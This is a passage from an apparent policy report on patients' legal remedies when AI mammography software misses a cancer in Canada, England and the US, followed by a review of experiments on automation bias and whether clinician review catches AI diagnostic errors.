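Only the first 100 patients are sure to have a doctor check the decision before they start treatment. Patients in the second group may already be using the cream when a doctor notices a mistake, although the doctor can still contact them. Most later patients may get no human review, because the weekly sample is meant to check whether the software works well overall.

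Five hundred patients should be enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the software made a serious mistake with one in 1,000 patients, such as treating a skin cancer as acne, there would be about a 61% chance that no such mistake occurred in the first 500. The company could then move to sampling without having found the fault.

The short list of drugs limits direct harm, and the pilot could help people who can't easily see a dermatologist. The greater danger is a delayed diagnosis. A patient whose "acne" doesn't improve can see a doctor in the usual way, but the stages of physician review don't include a way for her to request a review.

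## One missed cancer under the three countries' rules

If an AI system and a radiologist both miss a woman's cancer, her rights are much the same in Toronto, Leeds and Cleveland. In each city she can get her records, ask for a new reading and sue for negligence. But nobody has to tell her that the hospital used AI, and no complaints body can order the hospital to change its findings. Her rights differ more if no radiologist read the scan, or if an insurer refused to pay for another scan.

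The basic facts are the same in each city. Mammography software gives the woman's images a low score, a radiologist agrees, and she gets a letter saying no cancer was found. A year later she learns she has cancer, and a review finds that the tumour was visible on the original images. The NHS normally has two people read each screening mammogram, so the Leeds case assumes the AI replaced one of them. The Cleveland patient is 68, has Medicare Advantage and uses a private hospital.

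| What she wants | Toronto | Leeds | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told, without asking, that AI scored her scan | None | None | None |
| Copies of her images and records | Right | Right | Right |
| An explanation of how the hospital missed the cancer | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed |
| A fresh human reading | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed |
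| A change to the original report | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed |
| A complaint decision that binds the hospital | None | None | None |
| Compensation from the doctor or hospital | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed |
| Compensation from the software's maker | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed |
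| Repair or withdrawal of the software | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed | Possible but not guaranteed |
| *If AI alone cleared the scan:* a human review | Possible but not guaranteed | Right | Possible but not guaranteed |
| *If a private insurer refused another scan:* a binding decision without going to court | None | Right | Right |

### Finding out what happened

Ontario's AI provisions for public hospitals aren't in force, the UK's automated-decision rights don't apply because a radiologist took part, and no FDA rule requires a hospital to tell patients that it used AI. The woman can still ask for her records under Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act, the UK GDPR or HIPAA, and should normally get them within about a month. The records will show what the AI did only if the hospital kept the AI's output.

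She should ask for the score, any marks on the images, and the software's name and version. The Leeds hospital may well have all of these, because NHS Resolution advises NHS bodies to record which version of a tool they use and why clinicians followed or overrode it. The advice is meant to help the NHS defend claims, but a patient's lawyer could use the same records.

She can seek an explanation by complaining to the hospital. If the Leeds hospital's review classes the original reading as unsatisfactory, the duty of candour also requires it to give her a truthful account. The Cleveland hospital must answer her grievance in writing. Any of the three hospitals may be able to say what the radiologist overlooked, but they are much less likely to know why the software gave a visible tumour a low score, and these rules don't require them to find out from its maker.

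### A new reading, a corrected record and a complaint

The woman can't insist on a new reading in any of the three cities, though a veteran treated at Cleveland's VA hospital could bring a clinical appeal. Other patients can ask the hospital for one or take their images to another radiologist. A second reading a week after the all-clear letter might have found the tumour. A year later, her doctors know she has cancer, and a new reading is mostly useful as evidence of whether the first was careless.

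The original report will probably stay in her file in all three places, since it records what the radiologist thought at the time. In Toronto and Cleveland she can attach a statement of disagreement, and the Leeds hospital may add a note.

The ombudsmen in Ontario and England can only make recommendations, and Cleveland's Quality Improvement Organization can only judge the quality of the patient's care. She can also report the software to her country's device regulator, but she can't force the regulator to act.

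### Suing the doctor or the hospital

To win compensation for negligence, she has to prove that her care fell below the legal standard and that this caused her harm. Courts in Ontario and Ohio ask, in slightly different words, what a reasonably careful and skilled radiologist would have done. English courts use the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Since the later case of *Bolitho*, that body's opinion must also stand up to logical analysis.

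Under English law, a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without AI, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, which describes an example from *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this non-binding statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology. The UKJT published it in July 2026.

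#### When the radiologist followed the AI

If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the low score is a weak defence for missing it. English courts have decided similar cases that did not involve AI. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence over three women's cervical smears that screeners had wrongly reported as clear.

The patient's case is weaker if the tumour was faint. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that where a clinician used AI reasonably but its output was wrong, the defendant will argue that there was no breach of duty and the claim should fail. That argument is less convincing for a reading aid than for software that works alone, because the aid's maker expects the radiologist to read the whole image. The radiologist will also have trouble making that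 argument if she didn't understand the tool's limits.

Doctors' organisations worry about the opposite problem. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical man whose chest X-ray an AI system clears. A radiologist, reassured by the AI, also reports nothing significant, and six months later doctors find advanced lung cancer. Medical Protection thinks the doctor and the AI's maker should both be liable, but fears that the doctor could bear all the liability. Fotheringham and Smith's *Accidental injustice* likewise argues that English courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects.

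This may be unfair to doctors, but it doesn't necessarily leave the patient worse off. In Leeds she would normally sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. The trust's duty to her is *non-delegable*, meaning it stays responsible even if someone else does the work. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the trust therefore can't escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer. She would probably still have to show that somebody was careless. In Toronto she would usually sue the radiologist personally, because an Ontario hospital isn't generally liable for the negligence of doctors it doesn't employ. The hospital could still be liable for its own mistakes, such as installing the software without training anyone to use it.

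#### When the radiologist overrode the AI, or never used it

Suppose instead that the software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark. She would need a good reason, but she wouldn't automatically be negligent, since these programs produce many false alarms.

A jury could decide the case in Cleveland but almost certainly wouldn't in Leeds. Her decision might look especially bad to jurors. Bernstein and colleagues gave laypeople malpractice scenarios in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The laypeople were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had found the problem, according to the podcast Code & Cure. It did little to protect the radiologist if the AI had missed it too.

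AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reported on a later study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that made the bleed worse. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, with AI assistance, instead of once. These experiments measure first reactions to a short scenario, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and argue about the case.

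A radiologist might be negligent for not using AI. The UKJT raises this possibility for tools that are good at finding tumours, and a speaker quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* gives the example of a missed breast cancer. Such a claim would probably be hard to win for now, because many competent radiologists work without AI.

#### Proving that the delay caused harm

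A patient can prove carelessness and still lose because the cancer might have killed her anyway. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed diagnosis cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance because, even with prompt treatment, his chance of survival would have been below 50%. Ontario courts take a similar approach.

Ohio's Supreme Court, by contrast, allowed compensation for losing a less-than-even chance of survival in *Roberts v. Ohio Permanente Medical Group* (1996). On the figures in *Gregg*, a patient in Cleveland might recover about 17% of the full damages, while a patient in Leeds would get nothing for the lost chance. In all three cities, the patient could also claim for extra treatment, such as chemotherapy, if she could show that an earlier diagnosis would have made it unnecessary.

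Missing records can help her because, as Mandagere explains, English courts may judge a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach of duty made something hard to prove. A hospital that should have kept the AI's score but didn't might therefore lose the benefit of the doubt.

She also has to act in time. The basic limit is two years from discovery in Ontario and three years from the date of knowledge in England. In Ohio it is usually one year, with a separate four-year outer limit that has some exceptions.

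### Suing the software's maker

If the radiologist acted reasonably, the maker is an obvious defendant, but a claim against it is hard to win in all three countries. NHS Resolution expects patients to be far more likely to sue the NHS than a developer.

In England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes *strict liability*, under which a producer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the producer was careful. But the Act was written with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co suggests that it might cover radiology equipment with built-in AI, but perhaps not a chatbot. A program that the hospital downloads could therefore fall outside it. Even if the Act applied, the patient would have to prove that the software was defective, and one missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect if the maker says that the software will miss some.

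The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI as products, and to let courts presume a defect in some cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. It would also extend the *long-stop*, the final deadline for a claim, from 10 years to 25 where harm takes a long time to appear. Its final report is due in late 2027. Medical Protection expects similar EU rules to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026. Those rules won't cover software that was on the market before that date.

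The Leeds patient could also sue the software's developer for negligence. According to Mandagere, the UKJT thinks a developer may owe her a duty of care if it knew or should have known that its software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. She might still lose if a reasonable programmer couldn't have predicted the failure.

Ontario has no general strict liability for products, so the patient there would have to prove careless design, manufacture or warnings. Her best precedent is *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast-implant maker liable for not adequately warning surgeons that its implants could rupture. The company couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the surgeon might not have passed the warning on. Similarly, a software company could be liable if it knew that its program often missed tumours in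 dense breasts and didn't tell radiologists.

In Cleveland her chances also depend on how the software reached the market:

- **510(k) clearance.** In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let state-law claims go ahead against the maker of a cleared device, because the FDA had mainly checked that it was equivalent to an older one. Most newer mammography software has this kind of clearance.
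- **Premarket approval.** *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks most claims about an approved device's design or warnings, because they would add to the FDA's requirements. A patient may still be able to sue if the maker broke those requirements and state law imposes the same duty.
- **De Novo classification.** The law is less settled. The maker could argue that the FDA's special conditions for its type of device rule out some claims.
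- **Exempt decision-support software.** The maker has no FDA decision to use as a defence.

The device that the FDA checked most thoroughly is therefore the hardest to sue over. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient whom a device harmed but not the patients it helped, so it is badly placed to second-guess the FDA. This may be right on average, but it doesn't help the injured patient. Ohio's product liability statute is another obstacle because it defines a product as tangible property, and the maker could argue that a program isn't tangible.

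### If the AI alone cleared the scan

If the hospital sent the clear letter without anyone looking at the images, the Leeds patient would gain the most. Article 22C would entitle her to notice of the automated decision and to a human review. She should learn this at about the time she gets the letter, when a human reading could still find the tumour early.

Almost nothing changes in Toronto, although a patient in Montreal would have a similar right to respond under Quebec law. The hospital in Cleveland would have broken the federal mammography law, which requires a physician to interpret the images. The FDA could order a review of the facility's mammograms, but the woman couldn't insist on one. She might not have even that protection for other kinds of scan.

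Compensation could become harder to win, since there is no radiologist whose carelessness she can prove. She would have to show that the hospital was careless to use the software without a human check, or that the software was faulty. In Leeds, if the hospital had chosen well-tested software and monitored it properly, she could have a clear right to a review but no good claim for damages.

### If an insurer's software refused another scan

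Suppose the woman finds a lump a few months after the clear letter. Her doctor orders an MRI, but an insurer's software denies coverage because the mammogram was normal.

The Cleveland patient is now in a strong position, because she can use the Medicare Advantage appeals, which include an automatic independent review.

In Toronto and Leeds, a patient in the public system is more likely to face a waiting list than an insurer's refusal. If she has private cover in Leeds, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the insurer if she accepts it. She also has Article 22C rights if no human took a meaningful part in the refusal. In Toronto, the insurance industry's complaints service can only make recommendations, so she might have to sue. If Ontario's public health plan refused to pay, she could usually appeal to the Health Services Appeal and Review Board.

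A successful appeal gets her the scan but doesn't compensate her for the delay. Many Americans with insurance through their jobs can't get that compensation in court either. After *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), they can generally recover the benefit their plan wrongly refused, but not damages for the harm the refusal caused.

### Which gaps do ordinary remedies fill?

Canada's Directive and the US memo M-25-21 don't apply to ordinary hospitals, but this matters less than it seems because a hospital patient has a doctor who owes her a duty of care, other doctors she can consult, and courts that can award damages. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT reached a similar conclusion about AI in general, finding that victims have remedies even without a special liability law. Canada's recourse clause would only require that the Toronto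 patient be told about routes she already has, though the Directive's notice rules could help her.

It is also reasonable that device rules don't let her appeal a diagnosis, because another radiologist can look at her images sooner than a regulator could and knows more about reading them. But another radiologist can't give her the device maker's information about known failures and recent updates, and she may have to sue to get it.

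The rule that a clinician's involvement removes automated-decision rights is harder to defend. Its best defence is that negligence law applies a stricter test than data-protection law, because it requires the radiologist to have taken proper care and not merely to have taken part. But a negligence claim comes after the harm and can be expensive, while a review under Article 22C is normally free and could prevent the harm. A radiologist's agreement with the AI may also be a weaker safeguard than these laws imply. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reported that in cases where AI had wrongly cleared a mammogram, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it.

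Incident reports don't reopen a case, but the woman who already knows about her cancer can complain to the hospital. The gap mainly affects other women whose mammograms went through the same faulty version of the software and who still believe the letters saying their results were clear. They can't complain about an error they don't know about. Hospitals sometimes recall patients after discovering a series of errors, but the reporting rules don't automatically lead to a recall.

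A patient may also get no compensation if everyone was careful. This is true without AI as well, since a woman whose tumour was missed by two careful radiologists would get nothing. But AI moves part of the judgement from a doctor, whose work other doctors can assess in court, to a company that the patient may be unable to sue. The Law Commission's proposals would help with this.

The most serious gap is that she may never learn that AI was involved. If she doesn't know which software the hospital used, she can't send the regulator a useful report, find out whether the maker later corrected a fault, or sue the maker before the time limit runs out. Her records might tell her, but only if she thinks to ask for them and the hospital kept the score. A sentence naming the software in the original letter would solve most of this and be easy to add. Not being told matters less if her complaint is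 only about the radiologist. She can still complain, get a second opinion and sue the hospital without knowing about the AI, and doctors use other software that they may not mention to patients, such as the automatic electrocardiogram readers that *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives as an example.

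## Experiments on whether human review catches AI errors

In experiments, clinicians catch some AI errors but accept many others, and wrong advice sometimes makes them abandon a correct diagnosis. Clinicians who use AI still often do better on average than those who work alone, because the software prevents more mistakes than it causes. Both results matter to patients in Canada, the UK and the US, where the rules mostly rely on clinicians to notice the software's errors.

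### Do clinicians correct wrong advice?

The most direct way to test whether doctors catch AI errors is to give them advice that contains deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other group's recommendations had errors in three of the six cases.

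The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Using the advice was optional, and only about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The gap is also an average over all six cases, so the loss on the three faulty ones was probably larger. Every doctor had access to AI, so the trial didn't test whether faulty advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals included a baseline without AI, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below it, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

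Software that is wrong half the time is much worse than anything a hospital is likely to buy. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but each one might be harder to catch because doctors would have more reason to trust the software.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes the software made itself rather than planted errors. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the software's answers and cited sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

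In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the software was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They had all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so committing first doesn't fully protect against automation bias. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so reconsidering alone might account for some of the improvement.

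#### Misled, or wrong anyway?

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI result may have reached the same conclusion without it. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. They saw a wrong AI diagnosis in 120 readings, and their final diagnosis matched it in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI, and in only 12 did the AI change a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

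Some researchers define automation bias more broadly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By that measure, all 93 pathology readings would be automation bias, which overstates how much the software misled the pathologists. For patients, though, the other 81 readings are still failures of human review, because the pathologists missed errors that patients rely on them to catch.

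#### The 2023 mammography experiment

The best-known earlier experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

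| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they don't show that radiologists in ordinary clinics miss most of the cancers that AI misses. The researchers simulated the AI, made it wrong far more often than a good product would be, and counted any wrong rating, not only missed cancers.

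Experience helped but did not solve the problem. It helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine radiologists looked at AI marks before they read brain scans. False alarms swayed the inexperienced readers most and the very experienced ones not at all. However, the study had only three readers at each level of experience, and rejecting a false alarm is a different task from finding something the AI missed.

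#### What happens with real patients

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis use written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat a test, but may have much less time to check the software's advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. It found no systematic difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a serious mistake.

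### An illustration with 1,000 cancers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 women with breast cancer have mammograms. The AI misses 150 of the cancers (15%), and a radiologist reading alone misses 200 (20%).

If their errors are independent, the radiologist misses 20% of the 150 cancers that the AI missed, so both miss the same 30 cancers, or 3% of the total. If a negative AI result reassures her and she misses 60% of those 150, both miss the same 90 cancers, or 9% of the total.

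Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a faint tumour is hard for both software and people to see. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* includes data on 223 cancers that an AI system would have ruled out. Radiologists in standard care had also missed 82 of them, or 37%. The example looks like this with that rate added:

| Assumption about the 150 cancers the AI missed | Radiologist's miss rate | Missed by both |
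|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 20% | 30 |
| The same tumours are hard for both | 37% | 55 |
| A clear AI result also reassures the radiologist | 60% | 90 |

The software would cause about 35 of the 60 extra missed cancers, through automation bias. The other 25 or so would result from difficult images.

A miss rate of 60% is high but not implausible. In a French experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers could see the first reader's marks and missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), though some of those first readers were people rather than AI. In the Johns Hopkins data, radiologists missed 8 of the 17 cancers with a low AI score (47%). Neither figure separates misses caused by automation bias from misses of tumours that were hard to detect. Hall found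 that radiologists without AI had higher sensitivity on wrongly cleared mammograms, which is better evidence that the AI itself makes a difference.

The radiologist in the example can still miss fewer cancers with AI than without it. Alone, she misses 200. With AI, she misses the 90, plus any that the AI marked correctly and she dismissed. She would have to dismiss 110 of the 850 correct marks, about 13%, to miss as many as she does alone.

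However, the benefits and harms fall on different women. Many women would have their cancer found because the AI marked it, while a smaller number would have it missed because the radiologist saw the AI's result. The women in the smaller group have a legitimate complaint even if the hospital was right to adopt the software. This comparison leaves out false alarms, which could also make the software less useful.

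### What the Swedish screening trial shows

The Swedish MASAI trial, described earlier, is the best evidence that AI and radiologists can work well together on real patients. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both approaches correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, an earlier analysis found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%.

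ecancer also reported 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group, 75 against 89, but the researchers reported this only as a description.

These results measure how well the whole system performs, not how well radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The AI group could have done better because the software found tumours that radiologists would have missed, even if radiologists rarely corrected it. In that case, the trial would support using the software but would not show that human review is a strong safeguard.

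*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown higher detection. It also found that accuracy varied a lot between studies, and that neither study design nor year explained the variation. A Canadian or American hospital that buys a different program can't assume it will get the Swedish trial's results.

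### Do explanations help?

The FDA's exemption for some decision-support software is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the reasons for a recommendation won't rely primarily on it. Experiments only partly support this assumption.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians catch AI errors by asking 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only the predictions of a deliberately biased AI model. It fell by 9.1 points among those who also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, even though those parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis. The small difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

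Language models can produce written explanations of their answers, which might work better than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
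|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points, possibly chance | 25% to 31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points, possibly chance | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the ranked list, the last column refers to the first diagnosis listed.

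Radiologists clearly did best when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them judge whether the AI was right. But radiologists who saw it followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer, so some of the benefit probably came from better advice. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. That restriction excluded many of the cases in which AI could have helped most.

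The finding about the ranked list is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on one too soon. A list of five may look complete and discourage them from thinking of a sixth. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA was more concerned about software that gave a single answer, but this evidence suggests that offering several options isn't automatically safer.

Citations can also make a wrong answer persuasive. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each cited source supported the software's answer. Among doctors who were right at first when the software was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they thought no source supported the software's, compared with 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. A source may discuss the right disease without supporting the particular answer, and a busy doctor may not notice.

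Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. A doctor already inclined to agree with the software may have been more willing to see support in its sources. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained serious errors.

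Explanations are probably most useful when they point to something a doctor can check, such as a mark on a scan or a test result.

### Does the order of reading matter?

The evidence is mixed on whether it is safer for clinicians to give their own view before seeing the AI's answer than to see the answer before forming a view.

#### Human first or AI first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing doctors an AI's answers before and after they gave their own. The 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they gave their answers before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's answers first.

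The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. Seeing the AI's output first gave a clearer advantage, of 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. The AI was usually right in these cases, scoring just under 90% on its own, so following it early was a good strategy. That strategy may be a poor one when the AI is wrong, but the researchers didn't plant any errors and so couldn't test this.

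The experiment did find a problem with asking the AI second. When the AI saw the doctor's answers first, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when it went first. The doctor's answers evidently influenced the AI even though it had instructions to ignore them. Ploug and Holm's suggestion that another AI system could give a patient a second opinion would therefore work best if that system didn't see the first diagnosis.

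In a smaller study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who saw the AI's output together with the case likewise did about as well as doctors who saw it only after making their own diagnosis. Doctors in the second group each corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing the output. The comparison is weak because different doctors used each approach and only six saw the output from the start.

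The design of the software may matter more than the order. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to ordinary GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did very well on its own. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and they attribute their better results to the structured comparison rather than to a more capable model.

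#### A second reader who can or cannot see the result

In the French mammography experiment, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, Sossavi and colleagues randomly chose whether the first reader was AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which it was.

The second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague. Automation bias would have made them less likely to correct the AI. Telling them who had read the images first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%, which is a good reason to label AI results clearly for clinicians.

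Most of the AI errors that the radiologists corrected were false alarms, which harm patients less than missed cancers do. The radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Overall, screening found 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The study used images from one centre with an unusually high share of cancers, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the AI.

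Those second readers could all see the first reader's marks. The best argument for a blind reading is that a reader who can't see the AI result can't be swayed by it. Sossavi and colleagues describe an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two independent radiologists. The AI and one radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists had, but 38% more cases needed further discussion because the readers disagreed. Follow-up work suggested that radiologists gave AI marks less weight than a colleague's in those discussions. Independent reading therefore takes more time, and it helps only if people take the disagreements seriously.

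A direct test would randomly assign second readers to see the AI's result or not, then count how many of the AI's misses each group found. None of these experiments did that. The case for a blind reading, by someone who hasn't seen the AI's result, is still strong enough for a patient to request one, and it takes no more effort than any other fresh reading. Blind reading also matters in NHS screening programmes that replace one of two human readers with AI, because a woman no longer gets two independent opinions if the remaining radiologist sees the AI's result before deciding.

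### Do clinicians lose skill?

Human review could also get worse over time. Participants in the UK's AI Airlock predicted that clinicians would check less carefully as they got used to the software. Even clinicians who check as carefully as ever may become less able to spot problems without help.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study from Poland, suggests that doctors who use AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, may become worse at finding adenomas without it. Adenomas are growths that can become cancer. Before clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After the clinics introduced it, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell to 22.4%. The study compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or in how busy the clinics were could explain part of the fall.

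A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
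| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group was significantly better or worse after having AI than before.

The Norwegian trial is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish study. Its uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. Loss of skill after AI use is therefore plausible but unproven, and neither study covers radiologists who have used AI for many years.

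### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Many governments let officials use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. These policies depend on people spotting and correcting the algorithm's mistakes. If people can't do this, Green writes, the policies end up "alleviating scrutiny of government algorithms without actually addressing the underlying concerns". An official can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person overseeing it, and that person may take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

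Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public examine its case before the system goes into use. He doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove the human reviewer.

Green wrote about government, but the argument applies well to the laws in Quebec and the UK that remove a patient's rights over automated decisions once a clinician takes part. The experiments suggest that the protection a clinician adds depends heavily on who the clinician is, what they see and how often the software is wrong.

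Supporters of AI in medicine can reply that the trial results are better than Green's argument would lead one to expect. Screening with AI found more cancers in Sweden, and doctors using AI did better than doctors using ordinary resources in the trial by Everett and colleagues. In the lung pathology trial, AI assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones, while 12 right diagnoses became wrong when the AI was wrong. A rule that kept AI out of clinics until people could catch nearly all its errors would leave many patients with worse diagnoses.

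These trials show that particular combinations of people and software beat people working alone, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that automation bias makes AI useless. Green makes a narrower claim, which the trials don't contradict, because they don't show that adding a clinician makes any given program safe. The Swedish trial is close to what Green asks for, since the researchers tested the whole arrangement, including the radiologists, and published the results.

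The two sides would disagree more about what to do when the human adds little. In the trials by Everett and Spitzer and their colleagues, doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. Someone who trusts the software could take that as a reason to drop the human check, while Green would want proof that the software should be in use at all. Written cases can't settle this, because they leave out much of what a clinician contributes, such as examining the patient and noticing errors in the record.

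## Appeal statistics, incident reports and court cases

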